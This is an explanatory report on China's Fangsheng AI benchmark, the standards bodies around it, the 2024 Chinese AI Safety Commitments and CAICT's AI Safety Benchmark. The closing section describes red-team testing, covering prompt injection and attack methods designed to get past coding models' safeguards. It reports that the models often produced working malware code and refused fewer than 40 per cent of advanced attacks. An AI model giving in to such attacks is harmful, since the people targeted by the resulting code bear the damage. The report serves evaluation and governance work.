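# Fangsheng's role in Chinese government-linked AI evaluation and standards

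## Who runs Fangsheng and what it measures

Fangsheng (方升) is a benchmark system that gives large AI models the same tasks and scores their answers, so that people can compare them and track how fast the field is advancing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), has run regular rounds of Fangsheng tests since 2024. One English rendering of the name is "FactTesting". The Chinese name also refers to a square bronze vessel that the state of Qin used to set its standard measure of volume in the fourth century BC.

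The tests began with language models. They now also cover programming, robots, models that handle images and video, and agents, which are AI systems that work through multi-step tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser.

### CAICT and its ministry

CAICT (中国信息通信研究院, or 中国信通院) is a public institution (*shiye danwei*, 事业单位). Under Chinese law, a public institution is a body set up by state organs, or by others using state assets, to provide a public service such as research, education or health care. State universities and public hospitals are also public institutions. CAICT is therefore part of the state sector and answers to MIIT, but it is not a government department and has no general power to make rules or punish companies. Public institutions are funded by budget appropriations, service fees, or both.

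Much of CAICT's work is preparing drafts, measurements and advice for decisions by MIIT, the ministry that makes industrial policy for AI, telecoms and software. According to *中国信通院牵头的大模型平台系列行业标准发布* (2026), a short item from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), MIIT approved a series of industry standards in a numbered announcement in August 2026. CAICT had led the drafting of the standards, which cover the platforms companies use to process data for large models and to train and run them.

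CAICT also compiles statistics on the AI industry for the ministry. Its yearly survey, *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (中国信通院, 2026), puts China's core AI industry at more than 900 billion yuan in 2024, up 24 per cent on the year, with over 6,000 AI companies by the end of 2025. For the same survey, CAICT staff monitored how well eleven Chinese platforms served the model DeepSeek-R1, and found that the average share of successful calls rose from 87.01 per cent in February 2025 to 99.36 per cent in September. Fangsheng is a similar kind of work. CAICT describes long-running benchmark tests as a data foundation for "macro" decisions that lets policymakers frame industrial policy precisely and adjust it as models change. It also lists other uses, including choosing products and assisting regulators.

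CAICT is not a regulator. Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China must register with a different body, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). CAICT is also not an independent auditor in the ordinary sense, because it reports to a ministry whose job includes growing the AI industry. CAICT openly shares that aim, writing in the preface to the survey that it hopes to help the AI ecosystem flourish together with the industry.

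### The alliance that announces the results

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) also appears in accounts of Fangsheng. It is a consortium of companies and research institutes under MIIT's guidance, and its members include developers of large models. It has no powers of its own over companies. CAICT has used at least one of the AIIA's plenary meetings to present Fangsheng results.

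The two organisations share personnel. 中华网's *2026年服贸会“智能原生软件变革与创新交流活动”顺利举办* (2026), an organiser-style report on the portal China.com, identifies Wei Kai as the head of CAICT's AI institute. Baidu Geek Talk's *What Do the Latest AIIA FactTesting Benchmarks Reveal*, an account from the Chinese technology company Baidu, identifies him as head of the alliance's "overall group" in April 2025.

Baidu Geek Talk credits the AIIA with building Fangsheng, while CAICT credits itself and does not mention the alliance in that passage. CAICT's own survey also describes its safety tests in two ways, as CAICT's work with more than 30 partners in one chapter and as an AIIA initiative in the next. Most likely, CAICT's staff do the work and the alliance supplies the partners and a public platform. This matters for judging a result's official standing, because a result the AIIA announces comes from both a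 ministry's institute and an industry alliance, and a press report may mention only one of them.

### What the tests cover

By January 2026 Fangsheng had reached version 3.0. CAICT says it has four parts: a system of indicators, test methods, test data sets and test tools. In benchmarks generally, the indicators are the abilities to be scored, the methods determine how testers give a model a task and judge its answer, the data sets contain the tasks, and the tools are the software that runs the tests.

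CAICT's survey covers the whole field rather than only ranking chatbots, and it sorts abilities by how well models now perform and how fast they are improving. It rates basic reasoning, deep research, and the recognition of scenes and actions as strong and improving quickly. Planning and the physical handling of objects by robots are improving quickly from a low level. Models follow instructions and work across languages well, but progress there has slowed. They remain weak at learning on their own and interacting with people, and progress in both is slow.

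In the rounds up to December 2025, CAICT found that the overall ability of leading language models had risen 30 per cent since the end of 2024. Multimodal understanding (the ability to interpret images and video along with text) had apparently risen by more than 50 per cent, though the Chinese wording leaves some doubt about that number. CAICT's list of representative leading models includes American ones (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4, Claude 4.5) and Chinese ones (DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3, Doubao-Seed-1.6, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM4.5). CAICT finds the best Chinese models about level with foreign ones on basic abilities but clearly behind on reasoning, which it treats as one of the main reasons Chinese models trail overall.

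A separate Fangsheng agent benchmark compares agents with plain models. CAICT concludes that agents can complete more complex tasks than models alone and are becoming more autonomous.

Two other CAICT programmes are easy to confuse with Fangsheng. The AI Safety Benchmark, which CAICT began in April 2024, tests models' safety and security rather than their capability. The Trusted AI evaluation (可信AI) checks a product against a written standard and certifies a grade, while a Fangsheng score only shows how a model compares with others.

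### How CAICT builds and scores the tests

The published record is thin here. CAICT's survey describes several problems with model testing in general. Most tests still resemble school exams, and research on testing models in changing, realistic settings has only just begun. Good test data is expensive, since even machine-made questions need people to check them. Some developers cheat on leaderboards, either by training on the test questions or by passing off someone else's model as their own, and the methods for catching them are immature. Using one AI model to grade another saves money but brings in the grader's biases. Many popular tests also have little to do with how a company would use a model. As remedies, CAICT suggests harder and more realistic tasks, a mix of objective scoring and human judgement, and automation.

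All of this describes the field, and it is unclear how much of it applies to Fangsheng. The survey does not state how many questions test each ability, how much each ability counts towards the overall score, how often testers repeat a question, or who grades the open-ended answers. It also does not state what the 30 per cent improvement is a percentage of. Even if it is a rise in an average score, its meaning depends on whether the questions stayed the same throughout 2025. The move to a new version makes it quite possible that CAICT replaced the easy ones during the year.

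Keeping the questions secret is reasonable, because questions published online tend to end up in training data, and a model may then recall an answer without being able to work it out. But CAICT could publish the weights, the number of items, the margin of error and a few retired questions without helping anyone cheat, which would give outside researchers something to check.

### One release in detail: the first quarter of 2025

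Wei Kai presented Fangsheng's results for the first quarter of 2025 on 9 April in Nanjing, at the AIIA's fourteenth plenary meeting. Baidu Geek Talk reports that Fangsheng had by then completed six rounds since 2024 and tested more than 200 models, both open-source and closed. That works out to slightly more than one round per quarter.

The release had at least two rankings. Baidu's Wenxin 4.5 came first in basic capability, and its Wenxin X1 came first in reasoning. The plan for the rest of 2025 was to add multimodal understanding, generating images and video from text, and some early tests of autonomous agents.

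This account comes from Baidu, which won the contest, and the English version is a summary on a site that reposts other people's articles. There is no strong reason to doubt the two first places, since Wei Kai announced the results in front of an alliance full of Baidu's competitors. But the account doesn't include scores, the second and third places, or a list of the models tested, so readers cannot tell how far ahead Wenxin X1 was. Most of the article describes the merits of Baidu's products and where to try them, which shows that a high Fangsheng rank is also useful for advertising.

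If a Chinese model had the best reasoning score in April 2025, that is also hard to reconcile with the clear Chinese deficit in reasoning that CAICT described nine months later. The title of Baidu's article suggests that the April ranking may have covered only Chinese models. Foreign models may also have pulled ahead during the year, or CAICT may have changed the test. The published material does not show which explanation is right. Neither Wenxin model is among the nine that CAICT named as representative leaders in January 2026, although that list is open-ended and is not a ranking.

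### Fangsheng-Code 2.0

The most recent addition to Fangsheng is an upgraded benchmark for models and agents that write software, which CAICT released on 11 September 2026 during a trade fair in Beijing. A committee of the China Communications Standards Association (CCSA), which drafts industry standards, co-hosted the release event. 中华网 lists Fudan University, Tianjin University, Beihang University and Northeastern University as partners in the release, along with unnamed companies. Peng Xin, a professor at Fudan, introduced the benchmark, and Cao Feng, who heads the platform and engineering department of CAICT's AI institute, presented the results.

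*方升-Code2.0发布*, an article from the technology news site ITBear科技资讯, gives the fullest description of the coding test's design. Cao complained that earlier coding tests used tasks that had little to do with real development work, relied on data of uneven quality, and measured only one thing. Peng compared most of them to a contest of strength. Some models did well on the leaderboards but could not handle a company's actual code.

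The new version has more than 5,000 test items from real software projects. They cover writing code, repairing defects, writing unit tests (small programs that check whether a piece of code works as it should) and interpreting technical documents. The testers also have 287 selected cases, which they divide into basic, intermediate and expert levels. Presumably models face only these 287 in a round and the rest are held in reserve, but ITBear does not say so.

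Scoring uses five groups of measures, of which the article describes three. One is code quality, a familiar measure. Another, "engineering value", covers whether the code follows a company's conventions, passes an automatic scan for faults and would be easy for someone else to maintain. The third covers efficiency and cost, such as how much code a model produces in a given time and how many resources it uses. This approach is sensible because a model that solves a problem with unreadable code, at great expense, is of limited use to an employer even if the code runs.

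The test is too small to rank closely matched models reliably. If a model solves half of 287 cases, the sampling error on its score is about three percentage points, so a two-point gap between neighbours in a table means very little. If the cases are split evenly across four kinds of work and three levels, each combination has only about 24. ITBear's figures also need caution. The same article says Chinese coding tools handle 500 trillion calls a day, which would be about 60,000 for every person on Earth. The writer probably meant tokens, the fragments of text that models process.

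### The question of independence

The AIIA announces Fangsheng results, and its members include companies whose models Fangsheng tests. This is the most obvious conflict of interest, but perhaps not the most serious, because the announcement comes after the scoring is over. Company involvement in making the tests matters more.

An unnamed expert who worked on the coding benchmark Fangsheng-Code 2.0 told ITBear科技资讯 that it has arrangements with several leading technology companies to build the data jointly. At the launch, an evaluation specialist from Huawei described how her company applies the Fangsheng approach to quality checks on its own coding agents. Such arrangements make sense because realistic tasks have to come from real code, and companies own most of it. But a company that supplies test items sees them before its competitors do. Even if it never trains on them, the items will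 tend to resemble its own projects and coding style, which will favor its models.

Another CAICT benchmark, AISHPerf, covers AI hardware and the software that runs on it. For a new AISHPerf test of agents that maintain computing clusters, the Shanghai company Infinigence (无问芯穹) supplied close to ten billion records from its own operations, and experts reduced them to 103 test cases. 科技日报's *中国信通院发布AI Infra运维领域首个评测基准* (2026) reports this, based on information from the company. Infinigence is also one of the eleven platforms whose DeepSeek-R1 service CAICT monitors, so it supplies test material to the institute that measures its service. Fangsheng is a separate system and its practices may be stricter, but it comes from the same institute.

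In the survey, CAICT says it aims for a test system that is comprehensive, fair, scientific, standardised and objective. It does not describe rules that would secure this, such as keeping a company's items out of the test of its own model, letting an outside laboratory repeat a sample of the results, or giving developers a way to contest a score. It also does not say whether developers pay to take part. The universities behind Fangsheng-Code 2.0 could act as a check, since they have less to gain from any one company's success, but the published accounts describe them designing and presenting the benchmark and do not mention them auditing it.

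However, there is no evidence that any company has influenced a Fangsheng score, and one result is evidence against a simple bias towards Chinese models. CAICT reports that Chinese models clearly trail foreign ones in reasoning, a finding it would be unlikely to invent to please its ministry or its alliance partners. A ministry planning industrial policy needs to know where its industry is behind, which gives CAICT a real motive to get the national comparison right. That motive is much weaker for the ranking of Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei against each other, which is what the companies care about most.

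## How Fangsheng relates to national and industry standards

A standard is a document that specifies what a product must do or how to test it. A benchmark such as Fangsheng consists of questions and the scores that models earn on them. The two overlap when a standard describes a test method, but two laboratories can follow the same standard and still write different questions and publish different rankings. Fangsheng could therefore comply with a standard, or supply the method for one, without being a standard itself.

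Chinese standards come at three levels, each with its own approving body:

- National standards carry the letters GB, or GB/T if they are only recommended. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issue them.
- Industry standards cover one ministry's field and need that ministry's approval. Those for communications carry the letters YD or YD/T.
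- Association standards, marked T/, come from voluntary bodies, which adopt and publish them on their own authority. The AIIA's specifications, marked AIIA/PG, also belong at this level.

CCSA (2024) explains in a newsletter that national rules bar ministries from writing industry standards where a recommended national standard already exists, or for technical requirements that cut across ministries or industries. Industry standards also may not establish licences, certification requirements or official appraisal schemes, so even a published industry standard on benchmarks could not, by itself, make a Fangsheng score a condition for a licence.

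### The national committees

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes the security requirements for generative AI. In its survey, CAICT mentions these requirements and a standard on labelling AI-generated content as background to Chinese regulation. It does not claim in the survey to have drafted either document or connect them with Fangsheng. CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark is closer to TC260's work than Fangsheng is, because TC260 deals with security and Fangsheng with capability.

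SC42, a subcommittee of the national committee for information technology standards (SAC/TC28), handles general AI standards. It had produced roughly 80 or more national and industry standards by July 2025, according to *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work.

The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) has the strongest position here. Like CAICT, it is under MIIT, according to a translator's note to CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021). SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* (2026) lists 114 members. The chair and three of the vice-chairs are MIIT officials, and the secretary-general is from CESI. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Huawei and the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft and AMD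 also have seats.

CAICT is not on the parent committee's membership list, though it may still take part in the AI subcommittee or its working groups. Its absence is notable because it does so much standards work elsewhere.

### The national standard for evaluating large models

GB/T 45288.2-2025 is the national standard closest to Fangsheng's subject. The Standardization Administration of China published it as *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025) on 28 February 2025, and it took effect the same day. It is the second part of a series on large models; the first part covers general requirements. The drafters said they wrote it because China and other countries had produced more than a hundred large-model products and leaderboards, and users could no longer judge which products were good.

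More than 70 organisations drafted the standard. CESI comes first on the list, which also includes Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Zhipu and many other companies that sell models or chips. The list includes two of CAICT's partners in Fangsheng-Code 2.0, Beihang University and Tianjin University, but not CAICT itself.

The standard divides a model's abilities into understanding and generation, and lists 46 typical tasks, 30 for understanding and 16 for generation. The tasks include classifying texts, answering questions about a picture, recognising a speaker's voice, translating and writing code. Each type of model has basic tasks and enhanced tasks. For a text model, the enhanced tasks include mathematics, long documents and code. Testers move on to these only after the model has passed the basic tasks. However, the standard sets no pass mark, so each laboratory has to choose its own.

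Testers need at least 200 items for each ability. They run the test three times and average the results. For tasks with definite answers, the usual measure is accuracy:

Acc = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

TP and TN are the positive and negative cases that the model classified correctly. FP are the negative cases it wrongly classified as positive, and FN are the positive cases it wrongly classified as negative. According to the standard, accuracy is unreliable when one class is much larger than the other. For example, if 95 of 100 messages are harmless, a model that classifies every message as harmless has an accuracy of 95 per cent but misses all five harmful ones. For some tasks the standard therefore adds recall, TP / (TP + FN), which is the share of real positive cases that the model found and would be zero in this example.

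People score summaries and other open-ended answers from 1 to 5 on overall quality and on eight separate qualities, including relevance, coherence, truthfulness and harmfulness. Testers can also use another large model to score the answers, but people must then review its scores.

Two hundred items is a low minimum. If a model gets half of them right, the sampling error is about 3.5 percentage points, slightly larger than for the 287 cases in Fangsheng-Code 2.0. Running the same items three times reduces the error from variation between runs, but not the error from the choice of items.

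Fangsheng covers newer kinds of AI system than the national standard. It tests agents and robots, whereas the closest of the standard's 46 tasks is breaking a complex job into steps. Fangsheng has also ranked models separately on reasoning, which the standard treats mostly as a form of understanding. The standard covers audio more fully, with tasks such as speaker recognition that are absent from CAICT's account of Fangsheng.

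CAICT also reports an overall ability figure for leading models, whereas the standard has no formula for combining the 46 tasks into one score. A laboratory that followed the standard would still have to decide how much weight to give mathematics relative to translation, for example, and that decision can change how models rank. The standard does not mention Fangsheng, its test sets or its scores.

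### The ministry's own committee

CAICT has much more influence over industry standards. MIIT has its own AI standards committee, MIIT/TC1, the first technical committee of this kind that the ministry set up, according to Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2025).

Accounts differ on the committee's founding date because they refer to different steps. Feng's *Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent execs among Big Tech members on new China AI* reports that the ministry dated its statement 22 November 2024 but released it in December. The inaugural meeting followed on 27 December, according to Jiemian's *China launches AI Standardization Committee*.

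The committee started with 41 members, including people from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. Huawei's member, You Fang, also sits on the national committee TC28. MIIT/TC1 writes and revises industry standards on subjects including evaluation and testing, data sets, large models and AI risks.

CAICT runs the secretariat of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's standardization technical committee. The direct evidence for this is weak, because ChainCatcher's *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has established a Standardization Technical* (2024) is a cryptocurrency news site's relay of another outlet's report. But SESEC names the committee's secretary-general as Wei Kai, who heads CAICT's AI institute and presented Fangsheng's results in April 2025.

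The ministry approves standards, but a secretariat organises the meetings and manages the drafts, which gives it considerable influence over what reaches the ministry and when.

CCSA's AI committee, TC602, was set up in March 2018 and does preliminary research on standards, while MIIT/TC1 handles the industry standards, according to SESEC's *CCSA/TC602 and MIIT/TC1 Deepen Collaboration for AI Standards and its Applications*. In April 2026 TC602's vice-chair, Nan Xinsheng, said that mature results would either support MIIT/TC1's industry standards or become CCSA's own association standards. By that month MIIT/TC1 had more than 1,000 member organisations and 23 published industry standards, with another 261 under preliminary study or proposed as projects, SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* reports. SESEC's accounts of TC602 do not give CAICT's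 formal position on the committee.

CAICT's account of standards work in 2025 is mostly about MIIT/TC1 and mentions the national AI subcommittee in part of one sentence. CAICT reports 176 new standards proposals that year and more than 60 events to explain and promote standards, with over 870 people trained. MIIT/TC1 also stopped submitting drafts in batches and now reviews each one as it arrives. Large-model evaluation is one of its ten priority areas.

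One of the drafts in that area, 2024-1334T-YD, covers general technical requirements for benchmark tests of large models. Fangsheng's method is most likely to enter a Chinese industry standard through this draft, although the draft's title does not mention Fangsheng. In January 2026, CAICT still listed the draft under its project number.

The limits on industry standards could also be a problem for this draft. A recommended national standard now covers metrics and methods for evaluating large models, and large models are not confined to one ministry's industry. The draft's project number dates from 2024, before the national standard came out. The drafters will presumably argue that benchmark testing is a narrower subject, or that their draft covers things the national standard leaves out.

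MIIT has already approved other CAICT-led standards. Four of the platform standards it approved in August 2026 were due to take effect on 1 November, according to 第一财经. They apply to the software around a model and do not directly affect a Fangsheng score.

### The international standard behind Fangsheng

CAICT does connect Fangsheng with one document, a recommendation from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The ITU approved the recommendation, F.748.44, *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), on 16 March 2025. CAICT calls it the first international standard for benchmarking large models and says that it supports the whole testing process.

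ITU's published table of contents for the recommendation divides a benchmark into capabilities, data sets, method and tool, almost the same four parts that CAICT lists for Fangsheng. The recommendation then covers six abilities: understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. Fangsheng does not appear in the table of contents, although an appendix gives examples of benchmark tests in use.

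Fangsheng's rounds had begun in 2024, so the recommendation probably describes, at least in part, something CAICT was already doing. That is a normal way to write a standard, but it makes compliance with F.748.44 weak evidence of Fangsheng's quality, because CAICT was involved in both. ITU recommendations are also voluntary, and this one is neither a national nor an industry standard in China.

China's national standard on evaluating large models, with CESI as its lead drafter, came out only 16 days before the ITU approved the document that CAICT uses. By mid-March 2025, each institute had a written standard on much the same subject.

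### From alliance document to certificate

AIIA specifications gain standing when other bodies build on them. For example, T/ISC 0076, an association standard on large pre-trained models that the Internet Society of China published on 14 March 2025, cites two AIIA specifications as normative references, so their provisions become part of the standard. (The cover has the year 2025, but the page headers still have 2024.)

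T/ISC 0076 is voluntary, but a company that adopts it also adopts the alliance's rules. It requires companies to follow the relevant clauses of AIIA/PG 0141-2024 when collecting and preparing data, and to follow AIIA/PG 0074-2022 for the security of their infrastructure, data, models and services. China Mobile is listed first among the standard's drafters and CAICT third.

Fangsheng has not risen in the same way. T/ISC 0076 suggests testing comprehension, generation and reasoning with widely used public test sets, such as SQuAD for reading, APPS for programming and GSM8K for school mathematics. It does not list Fangsheng's questions for any of these abilities.

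Standards at different levels also share text without citing it. T/ISC 0076 and GB/T 45288.2-2025 use almost the same wording in their marking scales for human judges, both for overall quality and for four of the separate qualities, and several names appear on both lists of drafters. They came out two weeks apart, so it is hard to tell which wording came first.

Standards can also be the basis for certificates, as in CAICT's Trusted AI evaluation. SenseTime describes one case in *A First in China*. More than 60 organisations wrote a document on technical requirements and evaluation methods for multimodal models. CAICT's AI institute began evaluating products against it in January 2025, using over 30 capability indicators in four modules: core capabilities, comprehension, generation and specialised tests. SenseTime's SenseNova model received Level 4+, the highest grade.

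SenseTime does not give the marks behind the grade, the threshold for Level 4+, or the names of the 60 organisations. If SenseTime was one of them, it helped write the requirements that its product then met.

CAICT has used the same approach for robots. At the end of 2025, MIIT/TC1 had a draft industry standard on robot benchmark tests ready for approval, and an ITU study group had accepted it as a project. According to SESEC, CAICT had already based a first round of Trusted AI tests on the draft, covering nine real-world scenarios, and six companies had completed the evaluation. A benchmark can therefore be based on a standard and also belong to the certification programme, so CAICT's programmes are less separate than their names suggest.

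Even so, SenseNova keeps its Level 4+ grade if a competitor releases a better model, while a model at the top of a Fangsheng ranking would lose its place in the next round. A buyer who reads that a product "came top in CAICT's evaluation" therefore needs to find out which evaluation it was.

### Qiusuo, the rival system

CESI has its own benchmark system, Qiusuo (求索). Version 4.0 came out on 13 October 2026. Beijing News' *求索”4.0上线！国内首个人工智能全产业链评测基准发布* (2026), relaying a state television report, describes it as the benchmark system for China's national AI standards.

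| | Fangsheng | Qiusuo |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | CAICT | CESI |
| Written basis | ITU recommendation F.748.44 | National AI standards |
| Coverage | Language and multimodal models, coding, agents, robots | Hardware and basic software; models and intelligent systems; safety; industry uses |
| Tools | Test tools are one of its four parts | 16 tools, some with open-source light versions |

Qiusuo looks much broader than Fangsheng, partly because CESI groups model, hardware and safety tests under one name, while CAICT tests hardware under AISHPerf and safety under the AI Safety Benchmark. Fangsheng corresponds mainly to Qiusuo's section on models and intelligent systems.

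The open-source tools are a more important difference. Bao Wei of CESI said the light versions, which cover computing power, large models and agents, let companies repeat tests quickly for themselves. CAICT's survey mentions no such release for Fangsheng. Beijing News does not say whether CESI has also published the full question sets. Without them, outsiders could check the procedure but not the official scores. CESI has already run several rounds of pilot tests on products from industries including finance, electricity and petrochemicals.

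Qiusuo is said to be based on national standards, but that does not make its questions or scores a national standard. Beijing News does not list which standards the 16 tools follow. The connection is still plausible, because Bao Wei is one of the named drafters of GB/T 45288.2-2025 and CESI led that work.

MIIT therefore has two institutes with competing benchmarks. Its officials chair the national committee where CESI is strong, and the ministry approves the industry standards that pass through CAICT's secretariat. SESEC sees possible competition between the two standards committees. CESI has the better formal claim because national standards rank above industry ones. CAICT has closer links to the alliance of AI companies, and a committee that is producing standards quickly.

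The ministry may be content to have both. Two sets of results provide a useful check, since a model that does well on one and badly on the other deserves a closer look. But companies can also advertise whichever result is more flattering. As long as both systems exist, Fangsheng is not the national benchmark just because it belongs to a ministry institute.

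## CAICT's part in the 2024 AI safety commitments and in safety testing

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺), a voluntary text on how they develop and release AI models. CAICT drafted the text and published it through the AIIA, according to its report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* (2026). CAICT also serves as the AIIA's secretariat, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is the alliance's secretary-general, according to a CAICT announcement republished by the security news site Secrss (2025). It therefore makes little practical difference whether the Commitments are described as an AIIA initiative or a CAICT one.

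### The signatories and their pledges

The AIIA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists as signatories Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance's cloud company Volcano Engine, DeepSeek, Tencent, Huawei, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, China Mobile, and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. Moonshot AI is not listed, although CAICT counted Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking among the representative leading models in January 2026.

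The companies made six pledges:

1. Safety teams: appoint someone responsible for AI safety, set up a specialist team, define "realistic" risk baselines and manage risks throughout development and deployment. Companies that release open-source models also promise suitable safety measures for them.
2. Testing: have experts attack each model before its release or update to find its weaknesses, which is known as red-teaming. For large models, the priority is safety and reliability in understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and in fields such as medicine, finance and law.
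3. Data security: detect attempts to corrupt the training data, encrypt operational data and stop models from leaking business secrets or users' files.
4. Infrastructure security: monitor hardware and software, run regular penetration tests and prepare a response to incidents.
5. Transparency: disclose safety measures and tell the public what a model can do, where it is suitable and what its limits and risks are.
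6. Research: study the risks of new applications such as agents and robots, and share the findings.

The text contains no deadlines, pass marks or penalties. The companies accept oversight by "all stakeholders", but no particular body is assigned to check on them.

The commitments do not mention Fangsheng, and the testing pledge names no other benchmark. The pledge mentions understanding and reasoning, which Fangsheng also scores, but the companies promise to use specialist red teams to check how safe and reliable their models are in these areas. A company could do this without taking any CAICT test, and a high Fangsheng score would not be enough to keep the promise.

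*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes a stronger promise, to "perform continuous testing throughout the model's lifecycle", including alignment checks. Those words are not in the published English text, which requires tests only before a release or update.

### The missing thresholds

The AIIA's text can be compared with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company promised to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its most advanced models and defining the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. If a company could not keep the risk below that threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Zhipu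 was the only Chinese company among the original 16, and it later also signed the AIIA's text.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compares the Chinese commitments with the Seoul commitments for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He finds similar promises on red-teaming, transparency and internal organisation, sometimes in identical words, and concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one directly. The Chinese commitments cover data and infrastructure security more fully and specifically address open-source models. However, they lack the Seoul text's risk thresholds and its promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below them.

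A "risk baseline" could serve as a threshold, but the Chinese signatories do not have to publish their baselines or hold back a model that crosses one. If a company found that its new model gave useful help to someone building a weapon, and no safeguard fixed the problem, releasing the model would break the Seoul promise. The release might not break any of the six Chinese pledges, as long as the company had tested the model, followed its own risk procedures and disclosed the danger.

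Singer suggests that the government wanted to signal its support for AI and may have seen red lines as too restrictive. CAICT's own view of the risks is consistent with this explanation. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, summarises a November 2025 CAICT report in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*. The report gives the risk of humans losing control of very advanced AI a medium-low priority, because CAICT considers the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term.

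Chinese institutions do not reject thresholds in general. According to Zhang and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework with Concordia AI in July 2025 that has "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. The laboratory also helped CAICT present an update to the Commitments that month, but the update still had no thresholds.

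The Seoul commitments are stronger as written, but many companies have been slow to keep them. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, call compliance patchy worldwide and report that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments by October 2025. A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed frameworks that several signatories had published, though it was not always clear how far the companies had put them into practice.

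### The July 2025 update and the disclosures

CAICT led the release of the updated text, the China AI Safety Commitments Framework (中国人工智能安全承诺框架), on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutions that includes CAICT, hosted the event.

According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the first five pledges stayed the same. The research pledge now covers the misuse of AI in high-risk settings, but no longer mentions agents or robots. A new seventh pledge commits companies to international cooperation. The text does not define the "frontier" risks it refers to, although Yu Xiaohui warned in the same session that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials.

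Since March 2025, CAICT had also been collecting examples of how companies carried out the original pledges. In July, 18 companies disclosed their work, and a website run by CAICT and the AIIA presented 43 practices on topics such as team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. Concordia AI found the disclosures fairly generic, with little detail about individual companies, so readers can learn what signatories tend to do but can't check whether a particular company has kept a particular pledge.

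Five more companies had signed by then: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026, so four of them had not taken part in the July disclosure.

DeepSeek's absence from the second round of commitments is weak evidence that it had lost interest. Elmgren and colleagues call the company "conspicuously absent", but a reader's comment under their article objects that the Framework was a plan for follow-up work that companies had not yet been asked to sign, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it carried out the first round. The Framework supports part of this objection, because CnAISDA's members launched it in their own name and the published text lists no companies. CAICT also counts all 22 signatories under the original Commitments, though Zhang and colleagues describe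 the five newcomers as having signed the updated version.

CAICT announced in July 2025 that it would put the Framework into practice through disclosures and "test verification" (测试验证). In its governance report six months later, it still described these tests as future work that could confirm whether companies' disclosures were true. It did not name a benchmark for them. Neither the Framework nor CAICT's account of the follow-up mentions Fangsheng.

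There is little sign of a further round in 2026. China Daily reported in February that the International AI Safety Report 2026 had highlighted the voluntary commitments of 17 Chinese companies, the original number. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* ran no headlines about new AIIA commitments between May and late October, though a small update might not have made a headline.

### The AI Safety Benchmark

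The AI Safety Benchmark is the CAICT programme that most closely matches the testing pledge. It has over a million test items and more than 20 methods of attack, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads. The original 2024 tests covered legal red lines, data security and social ethics. Version 2.0, from 2025, covers content, protection, applications, scenarios and frontier risks.

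CAICT has compared Chinese and foreign safety tests. According to Concordia AI's summary of the comparison, both use similar methods, but Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions. A good result on a Chinese safety test may therefore provide little information about the severe risks that companies promised to measure in the Seoul commitments.

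The most detailed published results come from July 2025, when CAICT released an evaluation of 15 open-source models that write code. Nine were from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) in ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeff Ding. CAICT looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malware. It tested the models on turning written requests into code, rewriting existing code and explaining code.

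In its governance report, CAICT describes a set of more than 15,000 test items for coding models, presumably the one used for these results. The testers took pieces of open-source projects, created risky requests from them and added attack methods designed to get past a model's safeguards. The items cover nine programming languages, 14 basic functions and 13 attack methods.

| Rating | Number of models |
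|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

Turning requests into code was the most dangerous task. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of outputs needed no changes to cause real harm. The models refused fewer than 40 per cent of requests that used advanced attacks. They resisted 53.7 per cent of requests for malicious changes to existing code. They also made mistakes when explaining code, but CAICT considered the potential for misuse lower in that task.

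These findings are serious, and CAICT deserves credit for publishing them about leading Chinese developers. But neither Concordia AI nor ChinAI reports the cut-offs between the four ratings, so it is hard to tell whether a medium-risk model was close to a low rating or a high one.

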